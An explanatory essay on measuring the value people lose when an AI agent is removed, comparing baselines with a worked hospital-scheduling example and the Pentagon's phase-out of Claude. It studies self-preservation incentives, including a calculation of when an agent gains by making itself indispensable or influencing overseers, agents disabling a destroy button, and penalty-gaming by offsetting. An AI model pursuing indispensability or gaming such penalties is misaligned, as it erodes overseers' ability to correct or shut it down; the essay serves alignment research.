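# Choosing the baseline for measuring what people lose when an AI agent is removed

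## What removal cost is and why the comparison world matters

Removal cost is the value people lose when an AI agent they rely on stops running. An agent here is a software system that acts over many steps to pursue a goal, such as scheduling a hospital's operating theatres or running a company's network. Removal cost equals human value (how well things go for the people affected) in the world where the agent keeps running, minus human value in a chosen world without it. A large removal cost makes an off switch hard to use even when the switch works. One proposed remedy is to penalise the agent for that cost.

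The difficulty in measuring removal cost is choosing which world without the agent to compare against. There are several, and the choice changes the size of the figure and sometimes its sign.

The US Department of Defense faced a removal of this kind in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude, the first model it had brought into its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in February, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were behind on specialised government applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company's tools in March anyway, with a six-month phase-out. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users were slow to comply and others prepared to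 switch back once the dispute ended. According to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, users inside the department thought a full replacement could take up to that long, mostly to retrain tools, rebuild integrations and revalidate systems that depended on the model.

The move went faster than that. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that it was about 90% complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The dispute was over contract terms. The dependence arose because people found the model useful and built on it.

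The removal cost depends on the baseline, which is the world with which we compare the actual one. A phase-out baseline assumes an orderly migration. Michael, quoted in Vincent, said the transition had "been great" and that users of Maven, a military data platform, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Michael had a policy to defend, but if that judgement is right, the removal cost against this baseline was below zero. A switch-off-now baseline assumes an overnight cut-off in February, which the official conceded would have looked very different. A never-deployed baseline assumes the department had never adopted Claude, in which case it might have spent the time getting another model into its classified networks.

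### Why being hard to replace can pay

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the standard argument that staying on is useful for a wide range of goals, because an agent can't reach most goals after it is shut down. The usual worry is that an agent will therefore sabotage the off switch or lie to the people who control it, but it could get much of the same protection from shutdown without doing either.

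In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that because people can override an agent at any time, it should expect its full achievement minus a discount, which is the probability of an override times the resulting loss. Clark lists four ways the agent might respond to the discount. It can accept it, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers so that they find fewer reasons to intervene, or attack their power to intervene. To become indispensable, the agent must provide so much of what people value that they become less likely to intervene, which requires no adversarial act. Being that useful takes effort, and the plan fails if people build substitutes.

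In Clark's ledger, a response is worth the part of the discount it would recover times its chance of success, minus what the agent gives up to attempt it, minus the chance of provoking an override times the extra loss that would bring. As an invented example, let full achievement be worth 100, with a 20% chance of an override that loses 80. The discount is 20% of 80, or 16, so an agent that simply complies expects 84. Suppose that becoming indispensable would cut the chance of an override to 5%, which reduces the discount to 4 and recovers 12. Suppose also that the attempt has a 70% chance of working, that the agent gives up 3 to make it, and that it has a 5% chance of alarming the overseers into a harsher override that loses 90. The attempt is then worth 0.7 × 12 − 3 − 0.05 × (90 − 16) = 1.7 more than compliance. If the overseers keep a working substitute ready and the chance of success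 drops to 30%, the attempt is worth 3.1 less than compliance.

A benign goal does not remove the incentive. Clark argues that an agent that aims at human welfare has no reason to get rid of people, but it can lower the odds that a few overseers intervene without harming anyone. To remove the incentive, the agent would have to value people's informed control over it as an end in itself. Clark sees "too big to fail" as the same strategy.

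Clark also distinguishes earned indispensability, where accurately informed overseers understand their reliance on the agent, from captured indispensability, where the agent has degraded their information or their options. Earned indispensability is a sign of success, so a high removal cost alone doesn't show that an agent is dangerous. Removing an agent tomorrow may cause the same loss whether it does a great deal of good or has quietly run down every alternative. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing them with a world in which the agent never ran.

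*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the claim that advanced AI will be catastrophically hard to shut down. It finds that self-preservation being a useful means to many goals doesn't show that real systems will fight for it. That conclusion needs substantial further assumptions, and the experimental evidence is too thin to support it. Clark's ledger also covers only an agent that places no value on its overseers' corrections. An agent that is unsure of its goal, or expects people to catch its mistakes, can have reason to keep the override working. Clark doesn't say which of the four responses would win, since nobody can yet measure the quantities involved. The incentive is still worth designing against, even though it doesn't establish how agents will behave.

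Dependence can build up with no such incentive at work, as it did at the Pentagon. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?*, prompted by roughly that question from officials at a UK foreign ministry meeting, sets motives aside and lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: it gains power too fast, it gains power too quietly, it has redundant parts, other things depend on it, it can defend itself, or it spreads. When other things depend on a system, unplugging it is a worse idea because it damages them, and the people who value them have a reason to resist. The military users who stalled fit this well. Sourbut expects emotional attachment to matter perhaps as much as economic need, in which case a removal cost counted only in money will be too low.

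Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, and still find intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallbacks, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions reduce the removal cost. That cost therefore depends partly on the people around the agent, so a penalty on the agent alone penalises it for some things that its operators could fix.

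People can lose something when an agent is removed, even if the agent wanted to be shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a system whose goal is to shut itself down, but a sandbox prevents it from doing so. In the meantime, it helps people with many things and they come to depend on it. One day it escapes the sandbox and shuts itself down.

### From side effects to removal cost

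The idea of penalising removal cost adapts an older one. In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent with a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing, and the agent gradually settles on a policy, meaning a rule for picking an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as it can find. Rewards leave things out. A designer who rewards a delivery robot for speed may forget to mention the flower bed. An impact measure tries to cover all such omissions at once, by charging the agent for the changes it makes to the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that fits most of the proposals:

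reward = task reward − λ × deviation (actual state, baseline state)

The baseline state is where the world would be under some default course of action, usually one in which the agent does nothing. To define "nothing" exactly, designers give the agent a no-op, an action that does nothing for one time step. They can then forecast what would happen if the agent repeated the no-op, either from the start or from the previous step. The deviation measure turns the gap between the current state and the baseline state into a number. One such measure counts the states the agent can no longer reach, and another measures how well it could still achieve a range of goals. The penalty weight, λ, sets how strongly the deviation counts against the task.

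Suppose the robot earns 10 by cutting through the flower bed, with a deviation of 4, and 8 by going round, with a deviation of 1. Staying put earns nothing and changes nothing. If the weight λ is below ⅔, the robot cuts through the flower bed. Between ⅔ and 8 it goes round, and above 8 it stays put. The useful range is wide here only because the example uses favourable numbers. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment almost any ordinary action leads to a very different world, so a weight high enough to prevent harm may stop the agent from acting at all.

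They also show that inaction is hard to use as a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed this kind of baseline in 2017, meant a world where nobody had ever deployed the agent. Later work mostly used a world where the agent is present but takes no-ops. The two differ because an idle machine's presence can change what happens around it. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. If the agent is driving on a motorway, a no-op probably means a crash.

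A removal-cost penalty keeps the shape of the formula and replaces the deviation:

reward = task reward − λ × (human value with the agent running − human value in the baseline world)

Impact measures assume that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so large changes are suspect whether or not anyone minds. Removal cost counts only what matters to people, which requires more of the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a reference value for judging performance. Removal cost needs that reference value, so someone has to estimate how well off people would be in a world that nobody will observe.

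Removal cost also differs from many deviation measures because it can be negative, which happens when people would be better off without the agent. Subtracting a negative penalty then rewards the agent for doing harm. A designer can prevent this by treating negative values as zero. A harder problem is that an agent can reduce a positive removal cost either by leaving people better able to manage without it or by being less useful while it runs. Designers want only the first, and the choice of baseline determines which of the two lowers the penalty.

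### Three uses of the figure

During training, the penalty is computed repeatedly and the agent adapts to it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested an early impact penalty this way, comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing (a no-op) in small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent had to reach its goal without disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. The designer can rerun a simulator without the agent, which makes it easy to produce a comparison world that never happened. But the agent can learn to exploit a mistake in the baseline.

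An auditor would use the figure as a limit. A regulator might require, for example, that a hospital be able to lose its scheduling agent for a week without cancelling more than a stated number of operations. Nobody has to train the agent on that number, and if the hospital fails, the auditor can tell it to keep a second system or practise working by hand. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been mistaken to rely on a single model, whichever model it was. An audit should identify that sort of problem before the quarrel starts. Auditors have no ready-made scale. Sienicki and Sienicki include dependence and independent fallback capacity among six things that determine whether people can intervene, but decline to combine the six into an index.

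An overseer who has doubts about a running agent has to weigh the removal cost against the harm expected from leaving it on. *Human Control* (2023) formalizes such decisions as a sequence: the agent acts, a human responds with an instruction, the agent obeys or does not, the system shuts down or does not, and people end up better or worse off. An agent solves the problem if the expected human utility of this sequence is at least zero. Someone has to decide what zero stands for, which again requires choosing a comparison world. The model treats obeying and shutting down as separate steps because the agent may by then have created other agents that keep running without it. An overseer describing the "world without the agent" therefore has to specify whether those agents are gone too.

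These uses may call for different baselines. A training penalty or an audit can use a world that never happened as a baseline, but someone deciding whether to remove the agent can choose only among the futures that are still available.

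## Specifying the two worlds, with a worked example

To measure what people lose when an AI agent is removed, researchers have to describe two worlds precisely enough that someone else would get the same number. Clinical researchers face the same task. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, warn that sophisticated statistics often give precise answers to vague questions, which leaves doctors and regulators unsure how to use them. They recommend writing the protocol of the randomised trial that would settle the question, even if nobody will run it. The protocol states who takes part, which treatments they get, what outcome matters, when follow-up starts and ends, and how to compare the results.

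For an AI agent, the two "treatments" are keeping it and removing it in some stated way. The designer also has to decide whose value counts and how to measure it, what stops, whether people may use a replacement, and how long to keep counting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the measure of deviation in an impact penalty as separate choices, each of which can create its own bad incentives. Similarly, measuring welfare carefully won't correct for a badly chosen baseline.

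The example in this section is an invented hospital that uses a scheduling agent, Agent A, to plan its operating theatres.

### Whose value, and in what units

Patients, surgeons and the office staff who used to draw up the schedule all have a stake in Agent A. So do patients at the hospital across town, which takes the overflow when this one cancels operations. Leaving them out could make the loss from removing Agent A look too small.

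Welfare is the most direct thing to measure. Economists often express it in money, as the smallest payment a person would accept to give something up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*) offered about 2,000 US users a random sum between $1 and $500 each to go without all AI tools for a month. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50 but the median user only about $11. Using the mean instead of the median therefore makes the answer about eleven times larger, because some people would lose a great deal and most would lose little.

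Totals can also mislead when the number of users changes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the yearly value to US users at $183 billion in July 2026. That was higher than in March because there were more users, even though the value per user had slipped. The total removal cost can therefore rise while the loss per user falls slightly.

Attainable utility measures what someone could achieve if they tried. For the hospital, it might be the number of hip replacements that the theatres could complete next month, whether or not the managers plan that many. Krakovna and colleagues give a general form for such measures. The designer picks a set of goals, subtracts the value attainable in the actual world from the value attainable in the baseline world for each goal, and adds up the results. Some versions count only decreases, so they penalise the agent for leaving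 fewer options than the baseline would have, while others count changes in both directions.

Removal cost measures how much better the actual world is than the baseline, whereas a side-effect penalty measures how much worse it is. A designer who reuses code from a side-effect penalty therefore has to reverse the subtraction. Otherwise the code will penalize the agent for the damage it does, which may be worth penalizing but isn't removal cost.

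Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that these measures take the agent's perspective when they should measure what people are capable of. They propose a metric of human power. For one person it is

power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal the person might have, and the chance shrinks the longer the goal takes to reach. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals that people can reach reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. A theatre manager who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If removing the agent leaves only four of the eight within reach, the removal cost is 1 bit. Four outcomes that each come off half the time are worth much less. With ζ at 2 they add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits.

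This metric is attractive because nobody has to know what the manager actually wants. But the result depends on how the designer lists the goals, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a goal with many variations can distort the count. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out an earlier version, which counts the goals that people can reach given their information and cognitive abilities. Under that version, staff who have forgotten how to schedule by hand have lost power even if every tool they need is still available.

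The metric also has a parameter that limits how far gains to some people can make up for losses to others. When it is set to 2, taking away a person's last bit of power outweighs any gain to three other people who started with one bit each. Adding up money values sets no such limit. The hospital example uses plain units of welfare that add up across people, where 100 units is what the hospital would deliver each month if it had never used an agent.

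### What stops, and what people may use instead

"Switching off Agent A" could mean only that it stops writing new schedules, or it could also mean deleting next week's schedule, which it has already written, and its forecasts of how long each surgeon takes. A no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues treat as equivalent to switching the agent off for one step, would leave next week's schedule in place. An auditor worried that the schedule is faulty would want it deleted, and would measure a larger loss in the first week as a result.

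Whether the removal is temporary also matters. Heitzig and Potham analyse an agent that tries to maximise human power and can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A person has y bits of power while the agent runs and x bits without it, so y − x is the loss from removal. A working pause button gives the person one more choice, worth one bit, but pressing it takes away y − x bits until someone presses it again. When x and y are large and the agent gives the future almost as much weight as the present, it prefers a working pause button to no buttons if p × (y − x) is below about 1, where p is the chance that the person pauses it at any step. In a simulation with y = 100 and x = 90, the limit on p was about 1 in 11. The agent disables the destroy button under most settings, because destruction makes the loss permanent.

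Ordering people to stop using an AI agent can have a different effect from their actually stopping. Trial researchers similarly distinguish the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect if everyone had followed the protocol. Some military users were slow to give up Claude after the Pentagon's order, so a study comparing the department before and after the order would probably have understated the effect of losing the model.

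The designer also has to specify who loses access. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks. The average user wanted $55 if everyone else stayed on the platform, but was willing to pay $24 to have all the participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. For these students, changing the comparison world changed TikTok's measured value from positive to negative, though they had volunteered for a deactivation study and other users may feel differently. The value of map apps, which put less social pressure on non-users, stayed positive.

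If only one hospital in a region loses its scheduling agent, its surgeons may leave for another that still has one. If every hospital in the region loses the agent on the same day, the surgeons have less reason to move, but there may be no hospital with spare capacity for the overflow.

The baseline should also include whatever the staff would really use in place of Agent A, such as spreadsheets, the old software or another company's agent. A similar problem arises in clinical trials with rescue medication, a second drug for patients whose first treatment isn't working. Hernán and colleagues argue that researchers can't validly estimate the effect of withholding rescue medication from people who need it, because no doctor would follow such a rule. A baseline in which the hospital loses Agent A and leaves its theatres unscheduled has the same flaw, because the staff would find another way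 to schedule them.

How much the replacement matters depends on what else is available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked survey respondents about losing all AI tools at once, so nobody could switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. They found no significant difference in value between people who used several tools and people who used one, which may hint that the tools are close substitutes. If they are, the loss from removing just one would be worth far less than $124.50 a month. In the hospital example, staff may go back to the old software and their own judgement, but a new agent would take more than a year to buy and approve.

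### The formulas for removal cost and the penalised objective

Let V(on) and V(baseline) be total human value over the chosen period with the agent running and in the baseline world. The removal cost C and the penalised score J, which the agent tries to maximise, are then

C = V(on) − V(baseline)

J = V(on) − λC

Substituting the first line into the second gives

J = (1 − λ) V(on) + λ V(baseline)

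With λ at 0.25, three quarters of the weight is on how people fare with the agent and one quarter on how they would fare without it.

Writing J this way assumes that the agent's ordinary reward equals human value. Suppose instead that the hospital rewards Agent A for keeping the theatres occupied, while the penalty still depends on human value. A change that helps patients but doesn't affect occupancy or the baseline would then raise C and so lower the agent's score at any positive λ. If the reward were human value, the same change would raise the score as long as λ stayed below 1.

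### Twelve months at the hospital

Agent A has been running the hospital's theatre schedule for a year. If it keeps running, the hospital will deliver 130 units a month. If the hospital had never deployed it, staff would still be scheduling with the old software, and the hospital would deliver 100 units a month.

If the hospital switches the agent off today, the first month brings only 70 units, because the schedulers are out of practice and nobody has updated the old software. The hospital then recovers by 5 units a month until it is back at 100 in month seven. In a six-month phase-out, the agent handles fewer theatres each month while staff take over the rest, and value falls gradually from 125 to 100.

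| World | Months 1 to 6 | Months 7 to 12 | Total | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A keeps running | 130 each month | 130 each month | 1,560 | |
| Never deployed | 100 each month | 100 each month | 1,200 | 360 |
| Switched off now | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 100 each month | 1,095 | 465 |
| Phased out over six months | 125, 120, 115, 110, 105, 100 | 100 each month | 1,275 | 285 |

When the same agent is removed from the same hospital, people lose 360, 465 or 285 units, depending on which two worlds are compared. The phase-out figure is lowest partly because the agent still does some of the work for the first five months, which adds 75 units compared with never having deployed it.

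What happens to the patients over the year is the same in all three calculations, but with λ at 0.5, J is 1,380 against the never-deployed baseline, 1,327.5 against switching off now, and 1,417.5 against the phase-out.

### Benefit and dependence loss

The 465 units that the hospital loses by switching off now have two parts:

465 = (1,560 − 1,200) + (1,200 − 1,095) = 360 + 105

The 360 is benefit, or how much better the hospital does with Agent A than it would have done if it had never used an agent. The 105 is dependence loss, or how much worse off people are after removal than if the agent had never existed. It is the sum of the shortfalls below 100 in the first six months: 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5.

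A drop in performance after removal doesn't show that the agent has harmed anyone's abilities. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) points out that people may do worse simply because a useful tool is missing. To find out whether the people have changed, a researcher has to compare them with similar people who had a different history. The split above makes this comparison for the hospital as a whole. A surgeon loses benefit by giving up a good scalpel, but has a dependence loss if they have forgotten how to operate without a robot.

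Dependence loss also occurs outside invented examples. In the randomised experiments of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI assistant solved problems less well than people who had never used it. Sienicki and Sienicki expect that people who delegate important functions may also lose the resources and organisational capacity to manage alone. For the hospital, these losses would include the old software that nobody has updated.

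The split between benefit and dependence loss depends on the never-deployed figures, which are guesses about a world that didn't happen. The table keeps that world at a flat 100, but a hospital without Agent A might have been improving anyway. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the general point that the comparison group also changes, so the gap between two groups can widen or narrow even if the group that used the AI stays the same. Suppose the never-deployed hospital would have gained one unit a month, going from 100 in the first month to 111 in the twelfth. Its total rises to 1,266, benefit falls to 294, and dependence loss rises to 171. The total loss from switching off now is still 465, because that calculation doesn't use the never-deployed figures.

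Agent B is just as useful as Agent A while it runs, but it also trained the staff, cleaned up the hospital's records and left behind good tools that work without it. If the hospital switches Agent B off today, the hospital will still get 125 units a month, or 1,500 over the year. Measured against the never-deployed baseline, the loss from removing Agent B is 1,560 − 1,200 = 360 units, the same as for Agent A. Measured against switching it off now, the loss is 1,560 − 1,500 = 60 units.

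The same split works for Agent B, with a negative second part: 60 = 360 − 300. The 300 units are lasting value, meaning value the agent created that survives its removal. With λ at 0.5, both agents score 1,380 against the never-deployed baseline, even though the hospital would be far better off after losing Agent B than after losing Agent A. Against switching off now, Agent B scores 1,530 and Agent A 1,327.5, so whether training the staff raises an agent's score depends on the baseline.

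### How long to keep counting

Twelve months was an arbitrary choice. These are the removal costs of Agent A over other periods, if every world stays at its month-twelve level from then on:

| Horizon | Never deployed | Switched off now | Phased out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| 6 months | 180 | 285 | 105 |
| 12 months | 360 | 465 | 285 |
| 36 months | 1,080 | 1,185 | 1,005 |

With these numbers, the order of the baselines never changes, because all three worlds deliver the same 100 units from month seven. But their relative sizes change a lot. Over one month, the loss from switching off now is twice the never-deployed figure and twelve times the phase-out figure. Over three years, it is about 10% above the never-deployed figure, because the dependence loss stays at 105 while the benefit keeps growing.

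Small changes to the example alter the order. Suppose that preparing for the phase-out takes up 60 units' worth of staff time in the first month, so the hospital delivers 65 units that month instead of 125. Over one month, the phase-out now loses 65 units, the most of the three. Over twelve months it loses 345 units, again the least. An overseer who looked only at the first month would conclude that preparation makes things worse.

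A longer horizon can also change the order. Suppose that losing the agent pushes the hospital to modernise its old software, and that after either kind of removal it settles at 105 from month seven. Over twelve months, the loss from switching off now is still larger than the never-deployed figure, 435 against 360. Both reach 810 at 27 months. Over 36 months, the loss from switching off now is 1,035, below the never-deployed figure of 1,080.

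A designer can also give each month slightly less weight than the one before, instead of stopping at a fixed date. Heitzig and Potham do this with two discount factors. One sets how much value a goal loses when a person has to wait for it, and the other sets how much weight the agent gives to people's later power. Heavy discounting works like a short horizon. For Agent A, it puts most of the weight on the months just after removal, when switching off now looks worst.

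Multiplying a short measurement to estimate a longer period is risky. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to go without AI tools for a year, perhaps because they can put some tasks off for a month. At the hospital, multiplying overstates the loss. The first month after the switch-off brings a loss of 60 units, and twelve times that is 720, well above the true figure of 465, because the monthly loss shrinks as the staff relearn their jobs. Over three years, it also becomes hard to believe that the hospital can't get another agent, and a replacement would reduce the loss further.

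The start date needs as much care as the end date. All the figures above start from today. Counting from the day the hospital deployed Agent A, a year ago, would add 360 units of benefit if the agent was worth 30 units a month from the start. That is the right way to judge whether buying the agent was a good idea, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to switch it off, because patients who had operations last year will keep the benefit either way.

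## Comparing with a world where the agent was never deployed

The never-deployed baseline is probably what most people have in mind when they ask what an agent is worth. It works well as a test of whether they have gained from having one, but badly as a penalty on a helpful agent. Depending on its weight, the penalty either doesn't change the agent's choices or gives it a reason to stop helping.

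### A signal that might not arrive

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes a way to make a very powerful AI safe, even with a carelessly chosen goal, by penalising it for changing the world in important ways. The AI maximises u − μR, where u is its task score, R measures its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. The paper caps u at a level the AI can nearly reach without much trouble but leaves R uncapped, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

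Measuring R requires a baseline world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that the AI turns on only if a signal gets through a wire and something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world we would expect if we learned that the gas had blocked the signal. The designers can still use the AI they built, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, so they can make the chance of a blockage as small as they like, short of zero. *Reduced impact AI* describes the same device with an electron travelling down a wire.

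The noise serves the same purpose as the coin toss in a randomised trial. If power cuts decided whether the hospital's Agent A came on, the worlds without the agent would mostly be worlds with power cuts, and the comparison would count the effects of the power cuts as effects of the agent's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a conditional probability reflects what the AI's activation is evidence of as well as what it causes, but they use it for simplicity. A real hospital has no such noisy wire, so an auditor has to imagine the managers turning the product down for reasons unrelated to how well they were running the hospital.

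In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose the other version of inaction, in which the agent is present but always takes the no-op. A simulator can run this version from the starting state without any wire. The two versions may well give the same result in a grid world, but they could differ greatly at the hospital. Once the managers have installed Agent A, they might move two schedulers to other jobs and stop paying for the old software. If the agent then did nothing, the hospital would have neither the new schedule nor the old one.

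Suppose a hospital in that position delivered 90 units a month, or 1,080 over the year. The loss from removing Agent A would be 1,560 − 1,080 = 480 units, compared with 360 under the never-deployed baseline. The installation caused the extra 120 units of loss, but with the no-op baseline, they count as a benefit of the agent's work.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes between an agent that takes a no-op and a world where no agent is deployed. It has a table of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take, and a separate table for how the world changes when no agent is deployed. A no-op would be one of the agent's actions, so its table need not match the one for no agent. Armstrong and Levinstein try to make the two cases equivalent by sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is on. Any effect it has then comes from its decisions,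 not from people knowing that it exists. That might work for an AI that answers one question, but it won't work for one that forty surgeons check every morning, because they would know whether it was on.

### What the comparison does well

An agent's actions can't change what would have happened if it had never been deployed. If Agent A lets the hospital's old software deteriorate, an overnight switch-off becomes more disruptive, but the hospital would still have working software if it had never bought Agent A. However, the agent can influence the auditor's estimate of that world if the estimate relies on records the agent keeps. Auditors can limit this influence by collecting the data and committing to a forecasting method before deployment.

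The comparison also leaves out changes that the agent didn't cause. Comparing the hospital with how it was on the day Agent A arrived would be easier, but it would count the aging of the local population and the retirement of surgeons as effects of the agent. An agent penalized for every departure from day one also has a reason to interfere by stopping other people from changing anything. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that a baseline should describe what happens by default, even if the default is bad. The baseline is meant to filter out what would have happened anyway.

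The strongest reason to use this baseline is that only it shows whether people are worse off for having had the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* treats the value people would get with no agent as the line between beneficial and detrimental. Suppose Agent A had gone wrong and the hospital now delivered 95 units a month with it, or 1,140 over the next year. If the agent were switched off overnight, the hospital would deliver only 1,095 because the staff are out of practice. Against that baseline, the loss from removal is 45 units and the agent looks worth keeping. But the hospital would have delivered 1,200 units if it had never deployed the agent, so the loss against the never-deployed baseline is 1,140 − 1,200 = −60.

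Both figures are correct. The hospital shouldn't remove the agent tonight if it cares only about a year's operations, but it also shouldn't have bought the agent. Clark's captured indispensability and an honest mistake would both look like this from outside.

Even a small loss can put an outcome below the line. A robot that knocks over a vase, for example, leaves people worse off than if they had never deployed it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore adds a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. This is roughly the value that would remain if the benefits of past human effort were undone. The closer an outcome falls to orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. If orthogonal value for the hospital were zero, a drop from 1,200 units to 1,140 would be 5% of the way to that point.

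Removal cost so far assumes one agreed measure of human value. Non-obstruction is a condition that makes the same comparison for many goals at once, so nobody has to know which goal people really hold. For each goal g in some broad set, it considers how well people could achieve g if they tried, with the AI running and with the AI never turned on. The AI is non-obstructive if

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(never) for every goal g in the set

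Suppose the managers might want more operations, shorter waits or fewer night shifts, and that without the agent they could reach 60 out of 100 on whichever they chose. With Agent A they could reach 90 on operations, 80 on waits and 40 on night shifts. The average rises from 60 to 70, but the agent obstructs managers who want fewer night shifts, because they could have done better without it. If the managers could overrule the agent's schedule whenever they liked, the score for night shifts would probably return to about 60. People want an AI that accepts correction in good part because they can then steer towards whichever goal they turn out to have, without describing it perfectly in advance.

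Non-obstruction can be stated as a requirement that the removal cost be zero or more for every goal. It sets a minimum for the same quantity that a removal-cost penalty pushes down.

### What the penalty does to value the agent creates

The agent's choices don't affect V(never), the total human value if nobody had deployed it. Putting that baseline into the penalised score gives

J = (1 − λ)V(on) + λV(never)

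The second term is a constant, so the ranking of the options depends only on the sign of 1 − λ. The table compares three things Agent A could do over a year. It could keep helping (1,560 units), do nothing (1,200 units, if an idle agent leaves the hospital as it would have been without the agent) or harm patients (1,000 units).

| Penalty weight λ | Helps | Does nothing | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
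| 0 | 1,560 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,380 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1.5 | 1,020 | 1,200 | 1,300 |

When λ is below 1, the penalty shrinks the reward for helping but doesn't change how policies rank, even when some of them are gambles. This is because multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which expected score is higher. The designer doesn't need to estimate V(never), since any constant would produce the same behaviour. The penalty can still change the agent's behaviour if the agent has costs outside the formula. With λ at 0.9, helping beats idleness by only 36 units, so an agent that also pays 40 for the computing power it needs to help would do better to stay idle.

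When λ is exactly 1, the agent scores the same whether it treats patients well or badly. Above 1, it scores higher by doing nothing than by helping, and higher still by doing harm. If the designer counts negative losses from removal as zero, harm no longer scores higher than doing nothing. At λ = 1.5, the harmful policy then gets its unadjusted score of 1,000, and doing nothing scores highest at 1,200. The agent now scores highest by leaving people, in total, exactly as well off as if it had never been deployed. It can do this by doing nothing, or by helping half the patients and harming the other half by the same amount.

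Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar worry about their own penalty. The natural way to set μ is to start so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. They point out that one could take a million steps with the AI still doing nothing, then skip the useful range and enter the dangerous one on the next step. There may be no useful range at all, because the news alone that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI, so any action might count as a large impact.

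Their R counts many kinds of changes, so for some tasks there could be a middle range of λ where the penalty changes some rankings without making help unattractive. No such range exists when the penalty is removal cost and the reward is human value, because the penalty then goes from changing no rankings to making help unattractive at λ = 1.

The penalty is also the same for Agent A and Agent B, which trained the staff and left good tools behind. Both have a removal cost of 360 and the same score at every λ. So would an Agent C that deleted the old software on its first morning, provided the theatres ran just as well while it was on. Because the formula doesn't include what happens after a removal, the penalty gives an agent no reason to prepare people to manage without it or to leave their fallback intact, even though a penalty on removal cost was supposed to encourage both.

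The two agents differ in their dependence loss, and we still need the never-deployed figure to calculate it. But we have to compare that figure with the hospital after the agent is switched off, and a penalty on V(on) − V(never) doesn't include that comparison.

### Putting the vase back

All of this assumes that the agent's task reward is human value. The reward is usually something narrower that a designer could measure, and in that case the never-deployed baseline causes offsetting.

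The standard example comes from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will smash when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would break, so every moment it stays whole counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore lifts the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break as it would have in the baseline.

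Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets a reward of 1 for rescuing a vase and a penalty of 0.05 for each step on which the vase is whole but would have been broken without the agent. With ten such steps left, an agent that rescues the vase and then does nothing scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that rescues the vase and immediately puts it back, so that it breaks, scores nearly 1. Lowering the penalty doesn't help, because the agent has already received the reward and gains nothing by keeping the vase safe.

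Some impact measures may avoid this problem. A measure that counts only lost options should give little or no penalty for an intact vase, since people can do more with a whole vase than with a broken one. Removal cost still has the problem because it measures the value people gained from the rescue.

The problem becomes more serious with a more capable agent. The article *low impact* imagines an AI that cures cancer with as little impact as possible, and then keeps the number of deaths worldwide each year at what it would have been otherwise. It might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Agent A could do something similar but less dramatic. If it is rewarded for each hip replacement it books and penalized for the benefit to patients, it can book the operations and let the physiotherapy appointments lapse.

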